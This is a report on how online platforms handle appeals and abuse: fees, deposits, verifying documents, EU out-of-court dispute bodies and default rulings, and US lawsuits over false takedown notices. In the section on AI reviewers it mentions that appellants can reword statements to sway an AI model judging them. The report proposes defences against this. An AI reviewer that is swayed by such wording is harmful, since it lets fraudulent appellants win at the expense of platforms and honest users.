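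The Financial Ombudsman Service concludes that case quality improved and access was maintained, partly because direct complaints rose by 14%. The evidence for better quality is stronger than the evidence for maintained access. Direct complaints rose by about 22,000, while complaints brought by representatives fell by 78,000. If the uphold rates applied to all represented cases, about 21,000 of them succeeded before the fee and 2,600 after it. The uphold rate for direct complaints fell from 35% to 30%, so the extra direct complaints don't appear to have made up the difference. This estimate is rough because many cases were still open and some consumers may have settled with their bank instead, but it suggests that the fee kept out complaints that would have succeeded as well as weak ones.

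Representatives said that they often dropped lower-value cases, as the filing model predicts. Suppose a firm would earn £90 by winning a small claim that has an 80% chance of success. Its expected income is £72 and its expected fee is £110, so it turns down a client who would probably have won. Representatives also complained that paying the fee first and waiting for a refund strained their cash flow. Since April 2026 they have paid only when a case closes, except for the largest firms, which pay quarterly in advance.

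### An experiment with outside review

A fee may discourage fewer people with good cases if winners receive compensation as well as a refund. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) tested this idea with 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The students took turns playing a platform and a creator whose content someone had reported, although the instructions called the roles only A and B.

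The platform player had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, which stood in for deciding whether content was illegal. Answering yes removed the content and cost the creator 4 of 10 tokens. Platform players who wrongly left content up risked losing their earnings from several rounds, while those who wrongly removed it faced no such risk. This gave them the same reason to remove too much that hosts have under notice-and-takedown laws.

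Creators had more time to study the maze. They could pay 2 tokens for a counter-notice, which had a one-in-four chance of making the platform reconsider. In one version of the game, creators whose counter-notice failed could pay another 5 tokens to take the dispute to an outside body. If they won, they received 8 tokens and recovered the 4 they had lost, and the platform had to pay. Winning was therefore worth 12 tokens, so the 5-token fee made sense if the chance of success was above 5/12, or about 42%.

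| Last 15 rounds | Without outside body | With outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Disputes that ended correctly | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Players without the outside body contested 20% of takedowns in the first 15 rounds, then fewer as they learned that contesting rarely helped. This supports the idea that people with good cases stop appealing when they expect to lose. Players with the outside body used it in 90 of the 97 disputes where they could.

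Most of the improvement came from the outside body correcting mistakes. The share of first decisions that platforms got right rose from 61% to 74% on easy mazes but barely changed on difficult ones, presumably because players couldn't solve those in 15 seconds even when a mistake would cost them money.

The 75% is a best case, because Fiala and Husovec programmed the outside body never to make a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that compensation encourages people with valid cases to appeal. But a knowingly false complaint could never win, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fee would stop people from gaming a body that can be fooled. Even with a perfect body and a substantial fee, 32 of the 90 complaints failed, probably because the creators had also misjudged the maze.

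Fiala and Husovec suggest that calling the payment a deposit might encourage more people to use an out-of-court body, and that a charity or government could cover it for people whose content has little financial value. In the European Union, users already pay these bodies little or nothing.

### Waiting times and limits per person

AI can't shorten a compulsory wait. MetaFilter, an online community, charged new members $5 and made them wait before they could post. According to Atreja and colleagues, this put off likely troublemakers but not people who suited the community.

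Delaying the review of appeals works less well. If the wait is a week, a wrongly banned shop loses a week's sales, while a spammer with fifty spare accounts loses almost nothing. Someone can also file a thousand appeals at once and wait no longer than they would for one. It is better to review a first appeal promptly and, only if it fails, make the person wait before filing another.

A limit on appeals per verified person directly addresses mass filing, because the service will accept only three, say, however many letters an AI model writes. The limit doesn't affect someone with a single complaint, but it excludes people who can't prove their identity. It could also harm a news site that receives dozens of false takedown notices in one week, or a charity that appeals on behalf of many people. Counting only failed appeals towards the limit would protect most such sites and charities. The limit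 would still not stop the fraudulent seller, who needs only one appeal.

A service can deal with that seller by setting deposits according to what is at stake. It could make appeals free for ordinary users, within a limit, and require a deposit only from accounts that sell goods. An honest seller with a 60% chance of recovering an account worth $2,000 could reasonably risk a deposit of up to $3,000, while the fraudulent seller would not appeal if the deposit were over $105. A deposit of $150 would therefore deter the fraudulent seller but not the honest one. The service could take the deposit from sales revenue it already holds, so that an honest seller whose income has just stopped wouldn't have to raise the cash.

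## Reviewing appeals with people, AI and outside bodies

Making appeals expensive can't compensate for reviewers who are easy to fool. If a forged invoice raised the fraudulent seller's chance of winning from 5% to 20%, the highest deposit worth risking would rise from $105 to $500, so a $150 deposit would no longer deter the fraud.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The European Union's out-of-court bodies start with only the user's account of events, so they have had to work out what else a reviewer needs. *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), published by their association, ODS Network, lists the essentials: the original content in unaltered form, its timestamps and unique identifier, and the grounds for the platform's decision. A reviewer often needs context too. If someone reports a comment, the reviewer should see the thread it belongs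 to and the video that the thread discusses.

The service should supply the original material, because an appellant can crop a screenshot or upload an edited copy. It therefore has to keep removed material for as long as people can appeal, which is at least six months under the DSA.

The reason given for a decision has to be specific enough to test. *Complaint against Google Ireland Limited*, by the German non-profit Society for Civil Rights (GFF), argues that YouTube's reasons are too general. When YouTube removed a video as hate speech, the explanation it filed in the EU's public database restated the general policy, and it repeated the same text in the field for the facts of the case. An honest uploader can only guess which sentence caused the removal, and a second reviewer has no particular finding to check. Services have some reason to be vague, since a spammer can learn from a detailed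 answer. But a service can quote the offending passage and the rule without revealing how its software found the passage.

A reviewer deciding whether to believe an appellant should know if the account has blamed a hacker for five earlier violations. But the account's history can also mislead, because a reviewer who sees four strikes may assume the fifth is justified, even if the first four were mistakes that nobody appealed. It is safer for the reviewer to judge the content first and open the history afterwards, when deciding whether to believe the appellant or how severe the penalty should be.

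### Checking documents at their source

Many appeals depend on a document. A marketplace seller accused of dealing in counterfeits sends a supplier's invoice, an uploader sends a licence, and a locked-out user sends an identity card. People can forge all three with image editors or AI models, and MediaMuv's forged papers persuaded both YouTube and the intermediary. Reviewers should therefore spend less time on how a document looks and more on checking with its supposed issuer that it is real.

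| Document | What a forger can supply | Check at the source |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's invoice | Letterhead, order numbers, a working phone number | Call the supplier on a number from a public company register |
| Copyright licence | A signed contract and a helpful "rights manager" | Write to the owner at an address found independently |
| Identity card | A convincing scan, or a real card belonging to someone else | Use an official electronic identity check, or ask for proof of control over the account |
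| Earlier publication | A backdated web page | Look for the page in an independent web archive |

Suppose 1,000 sellers appeal with invoices, and 300 of the invoices are forged. If staff inspect them by eye and catch half the forgeries, they accept the other 150 along with the 700 genuine invoices, so 18% of the invoices they accept are forged. If staff contact the suppliers instead and catch 95% of the forgeries, 15 get through, or about 2% of the invoices they accept.

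Some genuine suppliers won't reply. If a tenth don't, and the marketplace treats silence as proof of forgery, it rejects 70 honest sellers. A reviewer who gets no answer should ask for a second kind of evidence, such as a bank record of the payment. Checking with the source also takes time and reveals the dispute to a third party, so it makes more sense for a seller's account or a music catalogue than for a deleted comment.

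### AI as the reviewer

The number of appeals gives platforms a strong reason to automate. The largest platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which uses the platforms' official reports. That count excludes Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes. Reviewing the complaints at one minute each would take 755,000 hours, or about 900 full-time reviewers. At five minutes each, it would take about 4,400 reviewers. Human review on this scale is expensive but possible for companies of this size.

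The figures don't show how many of those complaints a person read, and many users suspect nobody read theirs. In October 2025 YouTube removed several tutorials on installing Windows 11 on unsupported computers. Creators told the technology site Ars Technica that YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes, which they thought was too fast for a human. YouTube restored the videos and denied that automation caused the removals or the rejections. A person can also reject an appeal quickly by clicking a button without watching the video, so speed doesn't prove automation, but in either case the appellant hasn't had a real review.

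Researchers have found that the wording of a text can sway an AI model judging it. This matters more in appeals than in ordinary moderation, because appellants write their statements knowing that a reviewer will read them, and can revise them after each failure.

Letting AI grant appeals but requiring a person to reject them protects honest users from instant rejections, but it also automates the decision that people who game appeals want. A service could reduce this risk by having the AI review the original post again without reading the appellant's statement, and by limiting automatic restoration to material that would do little harm if the AI were wrong. A person would decide all other appeals, including any that rely on a document. AI can still help that person by finding the relevant rule, translating the post or listing the facts to check.

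### What Article 20(6) requires

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide internal complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of ...".

The wording could mean that a qualified person must take part in every decision, or only that staff must supervise a system that handles most complaints and step in when a sample or an alarm shows a problem. The words "not solely" favour the first, stricter reading, because the article applies them to the decisions themselves, and a complaint that no person has looked at seems to have been decided by automated means alone.

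Even the stricter reading allows very cursory review. A moderator who approves 600 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds to open and review each case. To make the supervision real, a service should give staff the authority to overrule the software without a manager's approval, enough time to read the material, and training in the relevant language and rule. It can then test reviewers by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to their queue. If they approve nearly all of these, the supervision isn't working. The service could also hide the AI's recommendation in a random sample of cases and compare reviewers' decisions with those they make when they can see it.

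### Corrupt reviewers and back channels

A human reviewer can take a bribe. In September 2020, US prosecutors charged six people with paying more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. According to the indictment, the insiders reinstated sellers and products that Amazon had suspended, some over safety complaints, and leaked confidential information that helped sellers with their appeals. Prosecutors valued the advantage to the sellers at more than $100 million. One defendant, a former Amazon employee, pleaded guilty and received ten months in prison.

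Outside its ordinary appeals process, Meta had an internal tool, known as Oops, through which staff could help friends, relatives and business partners recover their accounts. Staff filed about 50,000 requests through it in 2020. In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had dismissed or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over about a year for misusing its account-recovery systems, and that some had allegedly taken thousands of dollars in bribes. A slow or unresponsive appeal channel creates demand for this kind of corruption, because people who can't get an answer through the public form have good reason to look for someone on the inside.

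Assigning appeals to reviewers at random makes a bribe less useful. Suppose 2 of 200 reviewers are corrupt. A briber's appeal has a 1% chance of reaching one of them, but someone who files 100 appeals from different accounts has a 63% chance. If two randomly chosen reviewers must both approve a restoration, bribery works only when an appeal reaches both corrupt reviewers, which has a chance of about one in 20,000 per appeal, or 0.5% over 100 appeals. A second reviewer roughly doubles the work, so a service might require one only for valuable accounts and for bans on safety grounds.

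These controls fail if an employee can restore an account without an assigned case. The restoration tool should work only for the reviewers the system assigned to the case, and should record who opened which file, when and why. Auditors can then look for staff who view accounts outside their queue or repeatedly restore accounts belonging to the same consultant's clients. Services with an emergency channel for staff should let employees flag cases through it, but send those cases to the same random queue as all other appeals for a decision.

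### How an out-of-court body handles a dispute

An outside reviewer doesn't answer to the platform, but depends on it for evidence. By September 2026 regulators had certified eleven out-of-court bodies under Article 21 of the DSA. One of the busiest is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, the independent panel that Meta created to review its moderation. A case there goes through these steps, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026:

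1. The user fills in a free online form. The dispute may be about a suspended account, removed content, or content that the platform left up after a report.
2. The centre checks that it covers the subject. It doesn't take disputes about copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts.
3. It asks the platform for the content and other relevant information.
4. If the material arrives, the centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights.
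5. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision, which is a ruling for the user because the platform didn't supply the material. When the dispute is about content still online, staff may review it through the user's link instead.
6. The centre sends its decision to both sides. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to carry the decision out.

The law gives a dispute settlement body 90 days for an ordinary case and up to 180 for a complex one, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a page by the Czech regulator CTU. The user can still go to court at any time.

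Under Article 21(5), the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to reimburse it unless the body finds that the user "manifestly acted in bad faith". Bodies can charge users a nominal fee, but Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, report that none do. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, an Italian body dropped a €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator dropped one of about €10 in March 2026. Since users choose the body, a body that charges them a fee loses cases to free ones.

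Sullivan and his co-authors write from an industry partnership that represents platforms, which pay for the dispute system, but their history of the law supports their concern. The European Commission's first draft followed the fee model that Fiala and Husovec had tested in an experiment. The final law made the fee optional and the decisions non-binding, so the experiment's good results don't carry over to the system Europe adopted.

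A body that earns money from each case also has a reason to attract more cases, which it can do by ruling for users often. CCIA, an industry group, warned of this kind of forum-shopping in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) and asked for a framework to keep decisions consistent. No published comparison shows whether generous bodies draw more cases. Regulators could find out by sending the same sample of disputes to several bodies.

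### What the bodies have decided

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. It made about 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. It had the content in fewer than 3,000 of those cases, and ruled against the platform in 59% of that group. The remaining decisions, 72% of the total, were default decisions made without the content.

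| Subject of dispute | Decisions after reviewing content | Share against the platform | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| User's content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| All | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The default figures for the first two rows are estimates from the centre's totals. The 59% depends heavily on who files the cases. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about content left up, and won 68% of them. Without them, the share won for such content would be roughly 58%. Experienced campaigners choose their cases well, so their success isn't evidence that platforms wrongly leave up two-thirds of all reported posts.

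User Rights, a body in Berlin, has a similar mix. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it received 8,749 cases in 2025 and found 4,281 inadmissible. It considered the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of completed proceedings, but in only 72.1% of those where it did a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those went to the complainant. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, though they are open about how many of the rulings are procedural.

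EU-wide totals don't show this distinction. In the second half of 2025, users submitted 14,989 out-of-court disputes against the largest platforms. The bodies decided 7,770 and ruled against the platform in 6,641, or 85.5%. Maynard suggests that the strongest cases may be the ones that reach this stage, or that platforms may judge themselves too kindly. Default decisions are a third explanation, probably the most important. Appeals Centre Europe's rate is 88% with defaults and 59% without them.

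The rise over time fits this explanation. The European Commission reported that the bodies overturned only 52% of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these disputes soon produced most of its defaults. The two periods cover different sets of platforms, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a sudden collapse in moderation quality would be a much less likely cause.

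### Why platforms withhold the material

When platforms don't send an outside body the content it asks for, they either can't find it or refuse to share it, according to Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe (Jahangir, 2025, *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*). TikTok often said it couldn't locate posts, Courthouse News reported in an account of the centre's first year. Some of these failures are believable, because a large platform may store a post, the decision about it and the account's history in separate systems. But the centre says it collects the identifying details it has agreed with the platforms, so the remaining fault is mostly in the platforms' record-keeping.

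Another reason is that the case falls outside the law. Article 21 covers decisions based on information that a user shared, and platforms argue that many bans punish behaviour instead. The ODS Network accepts this for some bans, such as those for using malware or running several accounts to inflate engagement figures. It rejects the argument when a user is banned for repeated content violations, because each strike came from a particular post. It also objects to template replies that cite "account integrity" without naming the evidence or the exact rule. The network's position on repeated strikes is more convincing, because platforms could otherwise shield their harshest penalty from outside review by relabelling content violations as behaviour.

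Platforms also cite privacy as a reason not to share content. As of autumn 2025, YouTube had sent Appeals Centre Europe no content, and the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes a YouTube spokesperson as saying that the centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data". Hughes called this misleading and pointed out that other platforms had signed data-sharing agreements much faster. YouTube has since signed one and begun to send content, which suggests that the obstacle could always have been overcome. The privacy concern is stronger when a file includes private messages or other people's comments. The ODS Network says that EU data protection law permits the sharing, but it has asked regulators to confirm this.

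Smaller bodies have practical difficulties as well. According to Eder and colleagues, Austria's body reported that a complicated process for registering with a platform had hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study published by the European Commission in November 2026, lists five problem areas: eligibility, fees, informing users, exchanging case information and carrying out decisions. It describes the system as operational but its effectiveness as dependent on better cooperation and clearer law.

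### Can someone win by default without a case?

A person with no case can obtain a favourable ruling this way. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in fewer than 150 suspension disputes, and found that the platform was right in 65% of them. If the roughly 5,000 default decisions on suspensions involved similar cases, more than 3,000 went to users whose suspensions were justified. The true number could be lower, because platforms may be more willing to send the content when they expect to win. Most of these users probably appealed sincerely, since people often disagree with a ban that followed the rules.

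The bad-faith exception offers no protection here, because it applies only when the body decides for the platform, and a default decision favours the user. Staff also cannot easily recognise a dishonest complaint about a post they have never seen.

Default rulings often have no effect, which limits the gaming. At User Rights, complainants got what they wanted in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaigning organisations. Its staff had reviewed the content, but it knows of only a handful of decisions that the platforms carried out. A platform that ignores rulings based on a review of the content is unlikely to restore a fraudster's account because of a default ruling.

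But filing is free, so even a small chance can be worth taking. If the fraudulent seller had a 7% chance of recovering an account worth $2,000, filling in a form for a few minutes would be worth $140 on average. Complainants against TikTok at User Rights got what they wanted 69% of the time. Some of those successes were what the body calls immediate remedies, in which the platform reads the user's explanation and reverses its decision before any ruling. These made up 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases. They are probably a better target for gaming than default decisions, because the user gets the account or post back. The published figures don't show how often platforms reversed a decision because they had found a mistake and how often they did so because it was less trouble. A platform can find out by having other staff recheck a random sample of its reversals.

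Someone could also file disputes just to cost a platform money. If a dispute body charged the platform €100 per case, a group that submitted 1,000 hopeless disputes would cost it €100,000 and pay nothing. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2022) predicted that bad actors could take every removal to dispute settlement. In December 2025, Google, Meta and TikTok warned through their partnership of abuse and rising costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). So far, the number of disputes doesn't support these warnings. Users filed about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided, and none of the published reports documents an organised scheme to collect default rulings. But Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025,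 so the volume may not stay low.

Making default decisions binding would help honest users, whose wins now have no effect, but it would also let a banned spammer back in whenever the platform lost track of the offending post. A better rule would penalise the platform for not responding without automatically restoring the filer's account. After a default, the rule could require the platform to have someone new review the case, send the body specific reasons within two weeks, and restore the account if it still couldn't identify a violation. For bans over serious dangers, such as fraud or child abuse, a regulator could fine the platform for the missing records while the account stayed closed. A regulator would have to impose the fine because Article 21 doesn't allow a body to charge a platform more than the case costs to handle.

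## Penalising abuse without shutting out people with a case

A fine gives a platform a reason to keep better records, but it doesn't deter the people who file false claims. American copyright law leaves deterrence mainly to lawsuits under section 512(f), while the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing filings from persistent abusers. Lawsuits reach very few abusers, but suspensions affect many more people, possibly including some with a valid case.

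### What a victim has to prove

To win under section 512(f), a victim has to prove that the notice or counter-notice contained an important false statement, that the sender knew it was false, and that the service's response to it caused a loss. A victim who wins can recover damages, including costs and lawyers' fees. Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* reports that a Texas federal court held in September 2026 that the section doesn't authorise injunctions, so a victim can't use it to stop the next false notice.

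Knowledge is the hardest part to prove. In *Rossi* (2004), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a sender's good faith depends on what the sender actually believed, not on what a reasonable person would have believed. In *Lenz*, as Loren recounts, Universal Music tried to remove a mother's thirty-second home video of toddlers in a kitchen because of the song playing in the background. The same court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that an honest belief is still enough for good faith. Goldman had predicted that senders would simply testify that they thought about fair use and decided it probably didn't apply.

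The Channel 781 ruling in August 2026 largely confirmed this. The judge considered it irrelevant whether the television station wanted to censor its critics. According to EFF, the court could not reject the station's stated belief even if the court itself would have "reached the opposite conclusion".

Some courts have relaxed the standard by treating wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the facts) as knowledge. In a dispute an Illinois court considered in 2024, one seller of ovulation tests had told Amazon that a rival copied its product information. Amazon removed the rival's listing, leaving 174 units stranded or lost. The judge let the rival's claim proceed because the seller who complained may have ignored the possibility that copyright didn't protect the shared wording, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024). This approach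 would make it harder for bulk senders to escape liability by never looking at what they report.

It also applies to uploaders. In October 2025 a Florida court ruled against Golby, who had sworn in a counter-notice that his Shopify advertisement for a book was lawful. The court called his reliance on his suppliers' word wilful blindness.

Section 512(f) may also not cover false claims of ownership. Goldman, in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*, reports that a court held that it covers false allegations of infringement but not false statements about who owns the work. That would leave prosecution for perjury as the remedy for a notice that names a false owner, and Goldman says no such prosecution has ever taken place.

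### Why few victims sue

A false takedown notice supports a damages claim only if it leads to a removal. As JD Supra points out, a service that wants to recover the cost of fighting a false notice therefore has to take the material down first. But in the case about The Exposer's videos, a California court held that copyright owners could claim damages over a false counter-notice even if the material never went back online. The threat of restoration was enough, because a counter-notice forces the owner to sue within days.

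Even a victim who wins may recover little. In *Doeman v. George*, a record label sued a singer who had contributed three seconds of vocals to a song and then sent takedown notices claiming to own all of it. She didn't defend the case. Goldman reports that in January 2026 a magistrate judge recommended an award of about $19,000, roughly a sixth of what the label wanted. The lost streaming income came to $360.63. The judge cut the label's request for lawyers' fees from more than $57,000 to about $14,600, partly because some of the work concerned other defendants. Goldman doubts that the label will collect the money.

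He also doubts that the singer knew about the lawsuit, and thinks she might have owned the copyright in her three seconds. A default judgment can therefore penalise someone who had an argument to make.

The Copyright Claims Board offers a cheaper route, but it hears claims only against people who live in the United States and compensates victims only for losses they can prove. Victims may also be unable to sue under other laws. In September 2026 an Oregon court let an artist pursue a section 512(f) claim over notices sent to Etsy and Shopify, but dismissed the artist's claim for interference with business because section 512(f) displaces it.

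The risk to a professional abuser is small. Suppose an agency charges $3,000 per removal, and one in every 500 of its notices leads to a $25,000 award to the victim. The penalty then averages $50 per notice, or less if the agency hides its money or operates abroad.

### Who has won

| Case | False filings | Result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automattic and Hotham v. Steiner, 2015 | Notices against a blog | $25,084 | Default judgment |
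| YouTube v. Brady, 2019 | Dozens of notices | $25,000, an apology and an injunction | Settlement |
| Bungie v. Minor, 2024 | 96 notices | $8.1 million and an injunction | Agreed judgment |
| Google v. Nguyen, 2024 | Notices against more than 117,000 web addresses | An injunction but no money | Default judgment |
| Global Brothers v. Golby, 2025 | A counter-notice | Ruling for the copyright owner | Judgment without a trial |

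Oliver Hotham, a British blogger, published a press statement that a group called Straight Pride UK had sent him. The group then used a takedown notice to remove it from WordPress.com, which Automattic runs. In *Automattic Inc. et al v. Steiner* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California awarded $960 for Hotham's time, $1,860 for Automattic's staff and $22,264 for Automattic's lawyers. The court refused to award anything for emotional distress, chilled speech or damage to Hotham's reputation, the law firm Finnegan reports. For many bloggers, those are the main harms of a false notice.

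Christopher Brady used false notices to put strikes on YouTube channels, then offered to withdraw them for money. One of his messages demanded $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*. YouTube traced at least 15 identities to him, Tubefilter (2019) reports. YouTube also believed he had used an address obtained through the copyright process to send police to a user's home.

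Bungie, the maker of the game Destiny 2, took down a video that Nicholas Minor had kept online for eight years. He thought the takedown notice was fake and couldn't get information from YouTube or have the video restored, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2024). He then posed as a Bungie employee and sent 96 notices against other people's videos and Bungie's own, supposedly to expose the lack of transparency. The original notice was genuine, but a prompt explanation might have prevented the false ones.

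The $8.1 million is a poor guide to what other abusers might pay. Minor admitted what he had done and didn't oppose the ruling against him. He and Bungie then agreed on damages of $150,000 for each of 54 copyrighted works, according to TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices*. Bungie didn't have to prove losses close to that amount.

Google's *Complaint* (2023) accuses two men, apparently connected with T-shirt websites, of creating at least 65 accounts to attack competitors. The men, who were believed to live in Vietnam, never appeared in court. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that Google also won on breach of contract and asked only for an injunction. The court's order, *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), bars the men from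 creating Google accounts or sending false notices. Google can close any account it recognises as theirs, but enforcing an American order in Vietnam would be harder.

Most of these winners are companies, and Hotham sued alongside one. Channel 781's volunteers had free help from EFF and a law firm and still lost. Platforms also hold the account records. Even Bungie lost time because YouTube was reluctant to hand over user data, according to GameDaily's *Bungie sues the man behind fake Destiny 2 DMCAs for $7.6 million*. Platforms are therefore best placed to sue organised abusers, and they could seek compensation for the targets as well as for themselves. It wasn't clear whether Brady's victims would receive any of his $25,000.

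### Article 23 step by step

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, and the Act's introductory text set out this procedure:

1. The platform identifies someone who frequently submits notices or complaints that are manifestly unfounded. Losing several arguable appeals isn't enough.
2. It warns the person, giving its reasons and explaining how to contest a suspension.
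3. If the abuse continues, it assesses the case individually. It considers how many filings were unfounded, what share of the person's filings they made up, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, the person's intention.
4. It stops processing the person's filings for a reasonable period and sends a statement of reasons.
5. The person can contest the suspension, and the national regulator oversees how the platform uses this power.

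Considering what share of a user's filings are unfounded protects people who file often. A charity with 20 baseless reports out of 2,000 is very different from someone whose only 20 reports are all baseless. But the Act doesn't specify how often is "frequently" or how long is "reasonable", so platforms can set very different thresholds.

### What YouTube's 1.5 million suspensions might mean

Platforms published their first reports using a common EU template in early 2026. For July to December 2025, the largest platforms reported 1,654,304 suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints and only 438 for manifestly unfounded notices, according to Maynard. YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of the complaint suspensions, or 92%.

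The YouTube figure probably counts appeals, not people. In Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the previous six months, YouTube listed no suspended users because it hadn't restricted anyone's ability to complain. The report also listed 114,362 appeals that Google had suspended or not processed, all about ads on YouTube. Google reports ads and ordinary content separately, but Maynard's dashboard adds them together by default and leaves out the platforms' explanatory notes. If Google kept counting the same way, most of the 1.5 million are appeals about ads, and a single advertiser could have filed thousands of them.

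A different way of counting still wouldn't explain why the number rose thirteenfold. YouTube received about 2.2 million complaints, including those about ads, in the first half of 2025 and reversed about 867,000 decisions. In the second half it handled about 7 million complaints but reversed only about 670,000. A flood of junk appeals, perhaps from scam advertisers using automated tools, would produce this pattern. The pattern could also reflect a change in what Google counts as a complaint, since the new template took effect with these reports.

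Another reading is that platforms punish appellants more readily than false accusers. Excluding YouTube, services still reported about 137,000 suspensions for complaints, over 300 times the number for notices. Part of the gap may be because people file more hopeless appeals than notices, but a platform that accepts most notices will also rarely find one unfounded.

Google Maps may be an example. It received 935,387 notices in the first half of 2025, nearly all alleging defamation, and took 919,363 actions on legal grounds in response. One notice can lead to several actions, so the acceptance rate is uncertain, but it appears high. If Google removes an honest bad review because a restaurant owner calls it defamatory, the owner's notice looks valid in the records. Across all its services, Google suspended only 67 users for unfounded notices in that period.

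The figures are better evidence that platforms count different things than that there is mass abuse or unfair punishment. To choose between these explanations, regulators would need to know how many people were suspended, how many received a warning, and how many suspensions the platforms later reversed.

Wrongful suspensions can do real damage on a service where appeals often succeed. Google Shopping recorded 40,355 user suspensions for unfounded complaints in the first half of 2025. It also reversed its original decision in about 72% of the complaints it closed, so any merchant it wrongly suspended for abuse lost access to a channel in which most complaints succeeded.

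### What each penalty costs an honest person

Even an accurate system for detecting abuse can flag more honest people than abusers. Suppose 100,000 people appeal and 1,000 of them are abusers. If the system flags 90% of the abusers and 1% of everyone else, it flags 900 abusers and 990 honest people. Any penalty therefore has to be one that an honest person can recover from.

The table uses the wronged user from the earlier example, whose appeal has a 60% chance of success and is worth $30 on average. It also uses an assumed cost of $1 for each day this user goes without the account.

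| Penalty | Average cost to the wronged user | How an abuser can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' lower priority | $8.40 | Wait |
| One open appeal at a time | Nothing, if there is only one dispute | Open more accounts |
| $20 refundable deposit | $8, or $30 if the user can't pay | Pay, if the gain is large enough |
| Six-month suspension of appeals | $30 or more | Open more accounts |
| Lawsuit | Possibly thousands of dollars in legal fees | Hide or stay abroad |

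The delay costs the user $8.40 on average, because they lose $14 only in the 60% of cases where the appeal succeeds. The deposit costs $8 on average, because they have a 40% chance of losing $20.

A filing limit is usually the best first penalty, since most honest people have only one dispute. Google Maps and Google Play go further and don't accept repeat complaints from anyone, so they don't need to suspend complainants. But someone who later finds a missing licence should be able to reopen the case.

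A service should lower an appeal's priority only if the dispute can wait. Deposits make sense mainly for accounts that earn money. A service should suspend someone only after a warning and several filings that staff have found baseless, and sue only when it has evidence of deliberate fraud. Losing an appeal should never by itself count as abuse, because that would punish people who sincerely misunderstood a rule.

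False accusers need a different penalty because they harm other people, while a hopeless appeal mostly wastes a reviewer's time. After a false notice, a service could keep accepting the sender's notices but leave the material up until a person has checked each claim. An honest copyright owner would face a short delay but could still report infringement. This is also less risky for an American host than ignoring the sender, because a host that ignores a valid notice from a past abuser could lose its safe harbour. Everyone should still be able to report child abuse or intimate images, since refusing to read those reports would punish the victim.

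### Appealing against a penalty

People suspended from the complaint system can't use it to contest the suspension. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, redress should always be open to them. Google lets people it has suspended for submitting unfounded notices appeal to its legal department by post. Letters are hard to send in bulk, which deters automated abuse, but they are slow, and some people may not be able to send one easily.

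A better procedure would work like this:

1. The suspension message lists the filings that the service considered baseless and explains why.
2. The person can file one appeal per suspension through a separate online form, free of charge. They can also keep one ordinary dispute open while they wait.
3. Someone who played no part in the suspension reviews the listed filings. The service mixes them with other people's filings, so that the reviewer doesn't know which ones came from a suspected abuser.
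4. The reviewer decides within a week whether the filings were plainly baseless, not just whether they failed.
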